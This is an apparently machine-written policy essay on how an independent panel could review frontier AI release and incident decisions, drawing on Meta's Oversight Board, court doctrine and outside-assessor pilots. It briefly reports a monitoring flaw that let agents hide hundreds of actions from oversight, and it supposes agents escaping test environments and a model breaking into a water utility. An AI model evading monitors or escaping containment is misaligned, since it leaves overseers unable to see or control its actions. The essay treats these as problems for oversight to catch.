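A panel that admits the right cases still does little good if its members depend on the developer or can't see the evidence. Meta's Oversight Board, the closest working model for an AI panel, has solved some of these problems better than others. Several of its members now recommend similar bodies to AI companies.

### How a panel can lose its independence

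A developer that chooses the panel's members can pick people who already share its view of the risks, so it never has to pressure them. Letting existing members choose new ones from open nominations avoids this, although a panel that recruits itself may end up with people who think alike. The panel should also draw lots to decide who hears each case, so nobody can steer a case to a friendly group.

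Members need protection from dismissal too. If the developer decides whether to renew members' terms, a member who rules against it could lose the job. Long fixed terms prevent this, but only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as misconduct.

A developer that can't dismiss reviewers can still cut their budget. Even reviewers who refuse money may depend on a company for access to its models and free use of them, and the company can offer less of either if it dislikes a report. METR, a nonprofit, takes no payment for its assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it both access and free use, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

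The people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for a developer or may want to. A developer might also try to buy the firm they work for. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A panel can require members to declare such interests, keep them off cases about a recent employer, and bar them from joining a developer for a year or two after they serve. But rules that are too strict may leave nobody who understands the tests.

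Members who aren't engineers will rely on whoever analyses the evidence. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers. A panel in the same position would need enough engineers to check a sample by hand, and it shouldn't rely only on a model made by the developer under review.

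### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust. The company, then called Facebook, put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, and it can't take the money back. Members serve three-year terms. The trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases.

A founding member describes the board's weak points in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Meta chose many of the first members, including the author, though the board now recruits its own. Only Meta has ever contributed to the trust. The money already in it protects members during a dispute, but the board will eventually need more. The author says this reliance on Meta hasn't compromised the board's independence but would prefer a fund that the whole industry supports.

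Meta must obey the Oversight Board's decision on a particular post or account unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but can reject them. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both board members, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and say Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That percentage is the board's own figure. It combines full and partial adoption, so it's hard to tell whether Meta accepted the most burdensome changes.

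A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the two powers. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up, judging it newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to take it down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

Critics have objected to the board's narrow remit from the start. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of academics, journalists and campaigners formed in 2020, considered it too slow and limited to deal with the harm Facebook was doing. The critics' case became stronger in January 2025, when Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful content. The board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its normal procedure, but it had no power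 to stop them.

An AI panel that could reverse a single release but only comment on the developer's safety framework would have the same gap, because the developer could obey every ruling and then rewrite the framework.

### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, while rioters who wanted to overturn the presidential election attacked the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video on Facebook and Instagram. He told the rioters to go home but added, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it. He then posted a written message that described the attack as what happens when someone takes an election victory away from "great patriots". Facebook removed that too and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it made the block indefinite, with a minimum of two weeks.

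Facebook referred the case to the board on 21 January, the day after Trump left office. It asked whether the indefinite block was right and how to treat political leaders in future. The board received a statement from Trump's representatives and more than 9,000 public comments. It asked Facebook 46 questions, of which Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the platform's design had spread Trump's posts more widely.

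The board ruled on 5 May. It upheld the immediate action because both posts broke Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence and there was a serious risk of more violence.

The board rejected the open-ended penalty. Facebook's rules allowed it to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable an account permanently, but not to suspend one indefinitely with no criteria for restoring it. The board gave Facebook six months to choose and justify a penalty consistent with its rules for other users. Facebook had hoped the board would settle the matter, but the board refused to pick the penalty itself. It wrote that by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities".

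On 4 June, Facebook suspended Trump for two years, counted from 7 January 2021, and published a scale of penalties for public figures during civil unrest. It also agreed to adopt 15 of the board's 19 recommendations in full. Trump got his accounts back in early 2023.

Splitting the decision was sensible. An emergency can justify acting before anyone has worked out the full reasons, but that justification weakens with each week. A panel could have treated the June order on Fable and Mythos the same way. It might have upheld the first few days, while Commerce looked into the jailbreak, and sent back the part that ran "until further notice", with a deadline for stating what would end the order.

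The case also showed the board's limits. The ruling came 104 days after the referral, which would be far too late for most disputes about a model. Facebook wrote the new scale of penalties and applied it to Trump in the same announcement. Facebook had also failed to mention cross-check in its referral, a programme that gave posts by many prominent users extra review before Facebook removed them. In October 2021 the board called the omission unacceptable.

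Trump also sued Meta, which agreed in January 2025 to pay $25 million to settle, even though the board had upheld the initial block. A private panel's ruling binds the company that agreed to obey it but doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

### Board members' case for a similar body for AI

Yoshino and Lemos accept that legislation is necessary but think it will always lag behind the technology. They want frontier AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, these bodies should have:

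- funding that the company can't take back
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, removable only for cause
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both

By this standard, they find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but opaque. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep little-understood powers to override it.

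Suzanne Nossel, another board member, makes a related case in *Tying Tech to the Mast*. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A developer would similarly bind itself before it knew which release it would be tempted to rush. Yoshino and Lemos credit her with pointing out that Anthropic's constitution, the principles it publishes for its Claude models, has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights.

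The founding member writing in Just Security adds that a body which only hears cases after harm has happened is too slow for AI. The founding member says it should also warn of new risks and issue guidance early, and that its members should include engineers and public health specialists as well as lawyers. Issuing guidance could create a conflict of interest. If the panel had advised a developer on its safeguards in March, it would be reviewing its own advice in June, so different members would have to advise developers and review cases.

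All four writers have served on the board, so they have some interest in presenting it as a model. The board is also a better model for an AI panel's structure than for its standards. Yoshino and Lemos say that the board can rely on international human rights law, which Meta can't rewrite. That law helps in deciding whether a penalty is proportionate or someone had a fair hearing, but it's much less useful for deciding whether a model that breaks into a water utility in 2.5 percent of attempts is safe enough to sell. An AI panel would need technical thresholds, and developers currently write most of them.

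### A supervisor who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a more intrusive system in October 2026. Each frontier laboratory would have an independent team of supervisors working inside it, with the same access as employees. They could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
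- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, the sealed-off environment used for testing

A supervisor with a concern would first take it to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the laboratory's board, and then to an outside independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisors.

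A supervisor with that much power could do a lot of damage by mistake, so the paper proposes rules on what evidence a stop requires and how long it can last. In an emergency the supervisor could impose a short stop, but only the independent body could extend it. The laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal. If anyone overrode the supervisor, the record would include that person's name and the reason.

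The supervisor's decisions not to act would also be recorded and reviewed. This idea comes from banking. The Swiss regulator FINMA had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. In the invented case, a supervisor might have seen the 30 failed attacks and let the company release the model anyway. Nobody involved would have had a reason to appeal, as with a lenient FINRA fine, but a routine review of inaction could still have picked up the decision.

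The proposal leaves open who would hear the appeal and how long a short stop is. If the independent body had extended a stop, it would be a poor choice to hear an appeal against that decision. The body described in most detail would judge whether laboratories had given proper public answers about who holds control, and it would expressly not evaluate models. It would need engineers on call before it could decide whether to extend a stop.

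Its rules on independence are more developed. The body would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and none could come from a laboratory or fund under review. Only a majority of the other members could remove one, which would prevent laboratories from doing so but could let a majority expel a stubborn dissenter. No contributor could provide more than 20 percent of the money, so the body would need at least five contributors. If it had exactly five and one left in protest at a ruling, the others could not replace the lost share without exceeding the limit.

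The paper acknowledges that a contract is weakest in the most important cases, because a laboratory that stood to lose years of work from a stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. It also proposes that the stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, so that no company binds itself alone.

Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The paper received no funding. Its evidence comes mostly from 50 older mechanisms, from football refereeing to bank supervision, and the authors say these don't establish that the measures would work for AI.

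### What OpenAI lets outsiders see

A panel would need better access than OpenAI's outside assessors have. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. One of the flaws they found let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

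The results came out in October as a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers had no way to judge how much was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI replied that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape later work with outside evaluators.

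The November agreements improved on this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning.
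- OpenAI approves each person on the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce can publish nothing about the internal-only models, though the Safety and Security Committee gets the complete findings.
- If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

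Transluce says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

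Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the investigators can examine. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said the terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

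These terms may be enough for research on how models behave, but they wouldn't be for reviewing a decision, because none of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 would come closer, since OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions.

A panel would have to see the messages in which managers discussed the decision, test every version of the model involved, and interview any employee in private. The panel, rather than the Safety and Security Committee, would also have to settle disputes about access.

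Companies reasonably worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. In the summer pilot, the researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. A panel could accept those conditions without letting OpenAI choose the panel's staff or edit its ruling.

The panel could also allow time for repairs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That's reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But the panel should still issue its ruling on time and hold back only the details of the flaw.

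### How far to defer to the developer

Suppose the invented company decides to put its model back on sale. It says its safety framework allows any break-in rate under 5 percent, and that one break-in in 40 attempts is 2.5 percent.

But the framework requires 95 percent confidence, and one success in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 11 percent. The company has therefore misread its own rule. A panel should decide for itself what a published rule means, because outsiders relied on the words and not on what the company privately meant. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court similarly held that judges must interpret statutes themselves and not simply accept a government agency's reasonable reading.

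Courts usually defer much more on technical findings. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would not leak. It said a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges aren't scientists, and Congress had given the agency the job of making those predictions.

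Neither reason applies very well to a panel reviewing an AI company, because the panel would have its own engineers and the company makes money from the model it is judging. The panel should make a fresh judgement on the test that decides the case, and repeat the test if it can. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm and then compare their analysis with the developer's. The panel could still defer on smaller choices that competent testers make differently, such as which brand of control equipment to put in the replica.

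The panel has no reason to defer to the company on procedure. It doesn't need the company's expertise to determine whether the head of cyber testing's objection reached the chief executive.

Some questions are harder to classify because they depend on both what a rule means and how a technical system works. One example is whether a replica without real operators counts as "a realistic industrial control system" under the framework. If technical findings get more deference, the company will want to call every question technical. The panel should first decide what "realistic" requires, then ask its engineers whether the replica met that requirement.

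### What the panel can order

| Order | When to use it | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold | The decision was justified | The model stays off the market, and the panel publishes the reasons |
| Add conditions | The decision is acceptable with extra safeguards | The company can sell the model with its network tools switched off |
| Send back | The evidence or reasons are inadequate, but the company could still reach the same result properly | The company has 14 days to repeat the security firm's test without the hints and decide again |
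| Suspend | The risk is too high now but could fall | Sales stop until the company meets its own 5 percent rule |
| Reverse | No reasonable decision-maker could have reached this result | The panel cancels a release that broke a clear rule |
| Advise | The panel has no binding power, or the problem goes beyond this case | All developers should repeat any test that leads to a withdrawal |

Reversing a company's withdrawal is harder than reversing its release. If the hospital group won, the panel could in theory order the company to sell a model it considers dangerous. The company's engineers would then have to run a product they didn't trust, and the company might be liable if the product hurt someone. The panel should normally send such a case back, or order the company to keep the hospital group's service going for a few weeks while the group finds a replacement. Canceling a government restriction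 doesn't raise this problem, because the developer can still choose not to release the model.

Sending a case back can also waste time, because the company might repeat its decision with better-written reasons and the applicant would have to start again. The panel should set a deadline, specify what was missing, and keep the case so that the same members can check the new decision. Similarly, a final suspension should have a stated end date or condition for ending it, which Facebook's indefinite block lacked.

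Reviewers can sometimes only give advice, which is the weakest power they can have. If the company must reply in public, customers and regulators can at least see which recommendations it refused and why.

### The bird flu papers

A panel must also be able to change its mind. In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, wrote papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them before publication. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers back.

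In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The board met again at the end of March. Its members questioned the researchers, got a classified briefing and read revised versions of the papers that explained the risks more clearly. They also heard that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that nobody had found a practical way to share the details only with people who needed them.

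The board voted unanimously to support full publication of the Wisconsin paper, and 12 to 6 in favour for the Dutch paper. *Nature* published the Wisconsin paper in May and *Science* published the Dutch paper in June.

Voting on the papers separately was a good idea, since new evidence may settle one question and leave another open. The procedure was more doubtful. One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce its result, with too few speakers on the other side. The board was also reconsidering its own advice, so this wasn't an independent second review. An AI panel that reopens a case should let both sides answer the new evidence and include some members who didn't take part in the first ruling.

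The board could change its mind because its first answer had been the cautious one. If it had supported full publication in December and learned in March that the papers were more dangerous than it had thought, a second meeting would have come too late.

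## Where filters fail when the public bears the risk

A strict filter does little damage in a private dispute as long as four conditions hold: everyone affected is a party to the case, the parties agreed beforehand to accept a final decision even if it is mistaken, they bear the losses themselves, and the loser has a good reason to appeal. All four usually hold when two shipping firms arbitrate over a contract, so English courts can allow very few appeals under section 69 without doing much damage.

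Release and incident decisions often fail all four. In the invented case, the hospital group and the company know each other, but the water utility may serve a million people who have never heard of the model. If the company had published the weights, nobody could list the people at risk, because they would include future victims of attackers who hadn't downloaded them yet. An incident decision may affect only one organisation, but that organisation may not know it is affected. Australia couldn't contest OpenAI's silence in August because it didn't know there had been an incident.

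When the hospital group bought access, it accepted the company's terms, which might make the company's decisions final. The utility and its customers never agreed to any terms with the company.

A company loses money from a mistaken release, but it can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $5 billion causes $50 billion of damage, other people bear at least nine-tenths of it. A company may even gain from wrongly staying silent about an incident, since this protects its reputation while the affected organisation loses time to respond.

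The people at risk also have little reason to appeal individually. Suppose a release gives each of a million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. On average ten will die, but nobody would sensibly spend $50,000 on lawyers to avoid a risk that small. When a company withdraws a model, its customers notice at once and some can pay for lawyers. A panel that waits for requests could therefore become very good at correcting excessive caution while rarely reviewing decisions that allow too much risk.

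### Lawsuits that affect people outside the court

American courts ran into a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation*, Chayes (1976) described the traditional idea of a lawsuit, in which two sides argue about something that has already happened and the loser compensates the winner for the harm. In this model, the parties run the case and its outcome affects only them.

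Chayes thought this no longer described much of the federal courts' work. In cases about segregated schools, prisons or mental hospitals, judges had to predict what would happen under different plans. They consulted outside experts and issued orders that ran for years and affected many people who weren't in court. He called this public law litigation, and a dispute over a dangerous model has most of the same features.

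Chayes wrote that the traditional system was "relatively relaxed about the accuracy of its factfinding" because a judgment affected only the parties. A wrong finding moved money from one to the other. He argued that courts could not be so casual once their decisions affected everyone else. The same reasoning supports letting an AI panel hear a case because of a factual mistake alone, which most of the courts' filters don't allow.

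Chayes also discussed a case in which judges missed a pattern by looking at incidents one at a time. A trial judge in Philadelphia heard evidence of more than 40 incidents of alleged police brutality and ordered the city to improve its complaints procedure. In *Rizzo v. Goode* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that 19 incidents had violated people's constitutional rights but overturned the order. On Chayes's reading, the Court saw 19 separate claims against individual officers. A panel reviewing AI incidents could make the same mistake if a company's AI agents escaped from their test environments 19 times and did little harm each time. Each incident might be too minor to pass the filter, but together they could show that the company can't contain its agents. Applicants should be able to combine such incidents in one request.

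Chayes called his article on public law litigation a preliminary sketch. He thought courts had redrawn electoral districts reasonably well, had mixed success with school segregation, and might turn out to have failed badly at managing some state institutions. His account gives more support to the idea that public disputes need a different procedure than to the idea that judges run one well.

### Fuller's objection

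Lon Fuller doubted that courts should take on such work. He circulated the first version of his essay at Harvard in 1957, so Chayes could answer it two years before it appeared in print.

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argued that courts are distinctive because people take part in their decisions by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, which the judge has to listen to. This works when there is a definite issue to argue about, but works badly for what Fuller called polycentric problems, in which each part of the answer changes all the others.

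One of Fuller's examples was a collection of paintings that a Mrs Timken left to two museums in equal shares. Whether a museum should get the Cézanne depends on whether it's also getting the Renoir, so the museums can't sensibly argue about one painting at a time. He compared such problems to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others, and a pull twice as hard may produce a different pattern.

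In many release decisions, each option affects a different group of people, so the panel can't settle who should be heard until it knows which option it will choose. If a developer limits a model to 20 companies, those companies gain an advantage over their competitors. If it allows 200, more defenders can use the model, but more attackers can also get in with stolen passwords. Rival developers may speed up or slow down in response.

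A ruling that is reasonable in one case can also do harm when it is applied to every similar case. Fuller imagined a court finding a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the same reasoning applied to every crossing on the line, accidents during construction might kill more people than the underpasses saved. Similarly, a panel might reasonably order one company to run another 100 tests. If every developer then had to do the same before every security update, attackers would have longer to exploit the flaws that the updates fix.

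Fuller knew of only two suitable ways to handle strongly polycentric problems: letting a manager decide, or letting the people involved make a contract. For frontier AI, that means a regulator or a negotiated deal. This is a good objection to having a panel design release plans from scratch.

This objection is weaker against a panel that reviews someone else's decision. Fuller himself said that nearly all court cases have some polycentric elements, and that the question is when these become too important. Two sides can argue about narrow questions, such as whether the testers switched on the model's tools or whether the company followed its own rule. The panel can answer those questions and send the decision back, leaving the company or a regulator to choose the 20 customers.

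Chayes replied that the alternatives to courts have faults too. Regulators can become too close to the companies they regulate, and a legislature can't look at every case. A judge has to respond to a complaint and can call independent experts. But Chayes also reported Fuller's worry that courts doing such work rely on the respect they have earned by deciding ordinary cases. A new AI panel would not have earned that respect, so it would do well to begin with narrow questions.

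### Child maintenance and asylum under the same test

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Cart) v The Upper Tribunal* (2011) is probably the best test of what happens when judges apply a strict filter to disputes between individuals and the state. People who disagree with certain official decisions, such as a refusal of asylum or benefits, can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. If they lose, they need permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal. The Supreme Court had to decide when the High Court should step in after both tribunals had refused permission.

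Mr Cart was disputing his child maintenance payments. The other applicant, MR, came from Pakistan and had sought asylum, saying he had converted to Christianity. The judges considered three options for when the High Court could intervene: only in exceptional cases, such as a complete breakdown of fair procedure; for any legal error, as in the past; or only when a case met the test for second appeals, which requires an important point of principle or practice or some other compelling reason.

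They chose the third. Reviewing every alleged error would have taken too much of the courts' time, mostly on hopeless immigration cases. Lord Brown compared it to searching for "a very occasional grain of wheat on a threshing floor full of chaff". The exceptional-cases rule was too narrow because it could leave serious errors affecting many people uncorrected.

Lady Hale explained how such errors survive. The First-tier Tribunal follows a ruling of the Upper Tribunal and refuses permission to appeal because it expects the Upper Tribunal to refuse too. The Upper Tribunal then refuses because it thinks its own ruling is correct. If the ruling is wrong, nobody outside the tribunals gets a chance to notice. An AI company and the agency that supervises it could leave an error uncorrected in the same way if both relied on the same faulty test.

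The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed both appeals. MR's case had been decided on a finding that he was not a genuine convert, so the question of how Pakistan treats converts never arose. If that finding was wrong, the error was one of fact, and he had no way to correct it under the test.

Two of the judges said grave consequences could matter. Lady Hale thought the test could take account of extreme consequences for an individual. Lord Dyson suggested that a compelling reason might exist if an error of law was strongly arguable and had caused "truly drastic consequences". The Court of Appeal read these remarks narrowly a few weeks later in the asylum cases known as *PR (Sri Lanka)*.

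In *JD (Congo)* (2012), the Court of Appeal was a little more generous to people who had won at the First-tier Tribunal and lost at the Upper Tribunal. It accepted that, unlike most applicants, they had lost for the first time at the Upper Tribunal. That fact, together with very serious consequences, could help to make a compelling reason. But even the most extreme consequences were not enough without a sufficiently serious legal argument.

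An AI panel shouldn't copy that condition, because a water utility that could be attacked next week may have evidence that somebody ran the wrong test but no legal argument.

Lady Hale also found it ironic that the more troubling the type of case, the more necessary it had seemed to restrict review. People facing removal from the country have every reason to try every argument, so they file many weak applications along with the strong ones. If a panel for frontier AI received hundreds of requests that all predicted catastrophe, it would be tempted to tighten its filter in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

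### 0.22 percent or 3 percent

A review commissioned by the government reported in 2021 that 12 of the 5,502 applications made under the *Cart* test from 2012 to 2019 had succeeded, or 0.22 percent. The review had counted successes by searching published judgments. But when the High Court gave permission and nobody asked for a further hearing, it normally cancelled the Upper Tribunal's refusal without publishing a judgment. The search would therefore have missed most successes.

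After critics such as the Public Law Project pointed this out, the government put the rate at about 3 percent, or roughly 165 successes instead of 12. The government still wanted to end these reviews, and Parliament removed most of them in the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. The High Court can now intervene only in a few situations, such as bad faith or a fundamental breach of fair procedure. Parliament returned to something close to the exceptional-cases rule that the Supreme Court had rejected.

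The judges' time spent on each successful application depends heavily on which of the two success rates is used. The government estimated that the reviews took about 180 days of High Court judges' time a year. With around 690 applications, a success rate of 3 percent means about 21 successes, or 8 to 9 days for each. At 0.22 percent, each success would have taken about 120 days. Some people would think 9 days reasonable to keep someone from being sent back to persecution, but far fewer would accept 120.

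Neither figure shows how often the tribunals were wrong. An applicant could be right about an ordinary legal error and still lose because the point wasn't important enough. A mistake about child maintenance also counts the same in these figures as one that could lead to torture. Somebody would have had to reread a random sample of the cases the High Court turned away to find out how many were good.

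An AI panel probably wouldn't produce similar numbers. Failed asylum seekers know that a decision has gone against them and have a strong reason to challenge it, but most people at risk from a release don't know about it. An AI panel might get few requests, find that a third of them were justified, and still miss most of the dangerous decisions.

### When the company and the government agree

If a government agency approves a model and the company releases it, neither has a reason to ask for a review. Researchers who might have found a flaw in the agency's tests haven't seen the tests, so nobody applies and the filter has no applications to screen.

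Government involvement can make this worse, because an agency that has approved a release will share the blame if it goes wrong. The panel can't assume that the agency will speak for the public, so it needs someone else who can bring the case.

### Settling without a ruling

Settlement can also remove a case after someone has brought it. *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) compares settling a lawsuit to a plea bargain, because one side often agrees under pressure and the people who make the deal may lack authority to speak for everyone it affects. Fiss gives the example of a chief executive who settles to avoid embarrassing disclosures that the shareholders would have wanted to see.

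Much of this applies to the settlement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department over Fable 5. Anthropic could afford to litigate, but it was losing customers every day while its models were offline. It also knew less than the government about why the order existed. Neither side represented the customers who had lost access or the people who might have been in danger if the government was right.

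Fiss's critics think he went too far. *Three Things To Be Against* (2010) argues for more nuance on many of the issues he raised, and Issacharoff and Klonoff argue in *The Public Value of Settlement* that settlement benefits the public. The Fable case supports them in one respect, because customers got their model back after 18 days and a full hearing might well have taken longer.

The panel could let a settlement take effect at once but still rule on the original decision. US antitrust law has a weaker version of this. Since 1974 the Justice Department has generally had to publish a proposed settlement of a civil antitrust case and take comments for 60 days. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest, and nearly always finds that it is.

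A later ruling would make settling less attractive, because an agency might hesitate to lift an order that the panel could then call a mistake. The panel could reduce this problem by ruling only on the general question, which in the Fable case would have been how serious a jailbreak must be before the government orders a recall.

### Secrets and late rulings

The filter requires an applicant to identify a specific error, but the applicant may be unable to do so because the company or agency has kept the evidence secret. In such cases, the panel's cleared staff should read the file before the panel refuses the request. This would take perhaps a day or two for each request, and more people would see the secret evidence.

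Delay causes a different problem. In the traditional lawsuit that Chayes described, the harm has already happened and the court can order compensation. Compensation is much less useful if a model has helped someone poison a town's water. A panel that ranks cases by how much good a ruling can still do will put cases where the harm is complete at the bottom. This rewards companies for keeping quiet, because the longer a company waits to report an incident, the less a review of the delay can achieve. To discourage this, the panel could reserve a few hearings each year for incidents reported late.

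### When everything is new

A shortage of precedents limits the departure ground, but the importance ground admits too many requests. In the first few years, nearly every decision about a frontier AI model will raise an unsettled question that affects many people. If 50 requests a year are important and the panel has time for 12, it will have to choose among them in some other way, and the easiest way is to take the cases in the news.

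The panel could group requests that raise the same question and hear the one with the best evidence. For example, if ten companies each disagree with outsiders about how many failed attacks prove a model is safe, one good ruling could help in all ten cases.

But the first ruling could quickly become outdated. Suppose the panel decides in March that 60 failed attacks in a row are enough. That result can't rule out a success rate of 4.9 percent per attempt. By December, an attacker might be able to make 100 attempts cheaply with agents. If the true rate were 4.9 percent and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99 percent. Fuller thought courts could cope with complicated problems more easily if they were willing to reformulate their precedents as new facts emerged. An AI panel could make its technical rulings expire after a year unless it renewed them.

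### Sending some decisions automatically

Mandatory referral sends certain decisions to the panel whether or not anyone objects. These might include publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, releasing the first model to cross a new threshold, and restarting tests after an agent has escaped into a real network. Review would then not depend on someone applying for it, and it would take place before the decision could cause harm.

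The United States has tried this with experiments that could make dangerous germs more dangerous. Under rules adopted in 2017, when an agency of the health department wanted to fund research likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it had to send the proposal to a department-level committee. Only a handful of projects reached the committee in the first five years.

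One reason was that somebody first had to decide that a project belonged in the category. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded work on bat coronaviruses by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan. The health department's inspector general reported in 2023 that NIH never referred the research to the committee because NIH had decided it didn't meet the definition.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind in the meantime. The deadline passed without a new policy, and researchers still had no settled procedure for project review.

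An AI panel should define its categories by facts outsiders can check, such as whether the company is publishing weights or giving a model network access. "Dangerous" is a poor category because the company would have to judge its own model before anyone else did.

Automatic referral is also expensive. In the earlier example, a hearing and a month's delay cost $42 million, so ten referrals a year would cost $420 million. The panel could save most of that by spending three days on each referral and letting the clearly safe ones go ahead, but companies would soon learn how to make their applications look clearly safe.

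### Cases the panel opens itself

A panel needs fewer fixed categories if it can open cases on its own initiative, much as FINRA's council can review decisions that nobody has appealed. It can then follow up a newspaper report, an anonymous tip or a strange pattern in company records.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows both the benefits and the risks of standing reviews that don't depend on a complaint. The government set it up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, with members from government agencies and private companies. In 2024, without any customer having to sue, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service, and it strongly criticised the company's security culture.

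But the board didn't really control its own agenda, because the Secretary of Homeland Security decided when to convene it. It also couldn't force companies to hand over evidence. Under the executive order that created it, the board was supposed to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into several US agencies, but it never reviewed that hack.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. An AI panel would need the power to demand documents and a statute that protected its members and budget. It would also need to publish a list of the serious cases it had considered but declined to review, with short reasons, so that people could see whether it was avoiding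 powerful companies.

### A public advocate

A public advocate would be an independent office, with its own engineers and lawyers, that asks for reviews on behalf of people who can't. In the invented case, it could have seen the company's decision record in February and argued that 30 failed attacks were too few. It could also oppose a settlement.

Chayes suggested that judges could appoint guardians for interests that nobody represented in a lawsuit. The US court that approves secret surveillance has a similar arrangement. It usually hears only from the government, but since 2015 it has been able to ask security-cleared outsiders for another view. It normally has to appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law. The outsider can't appeal if the government wins, which would be a serious weakness in an advocate for the public.

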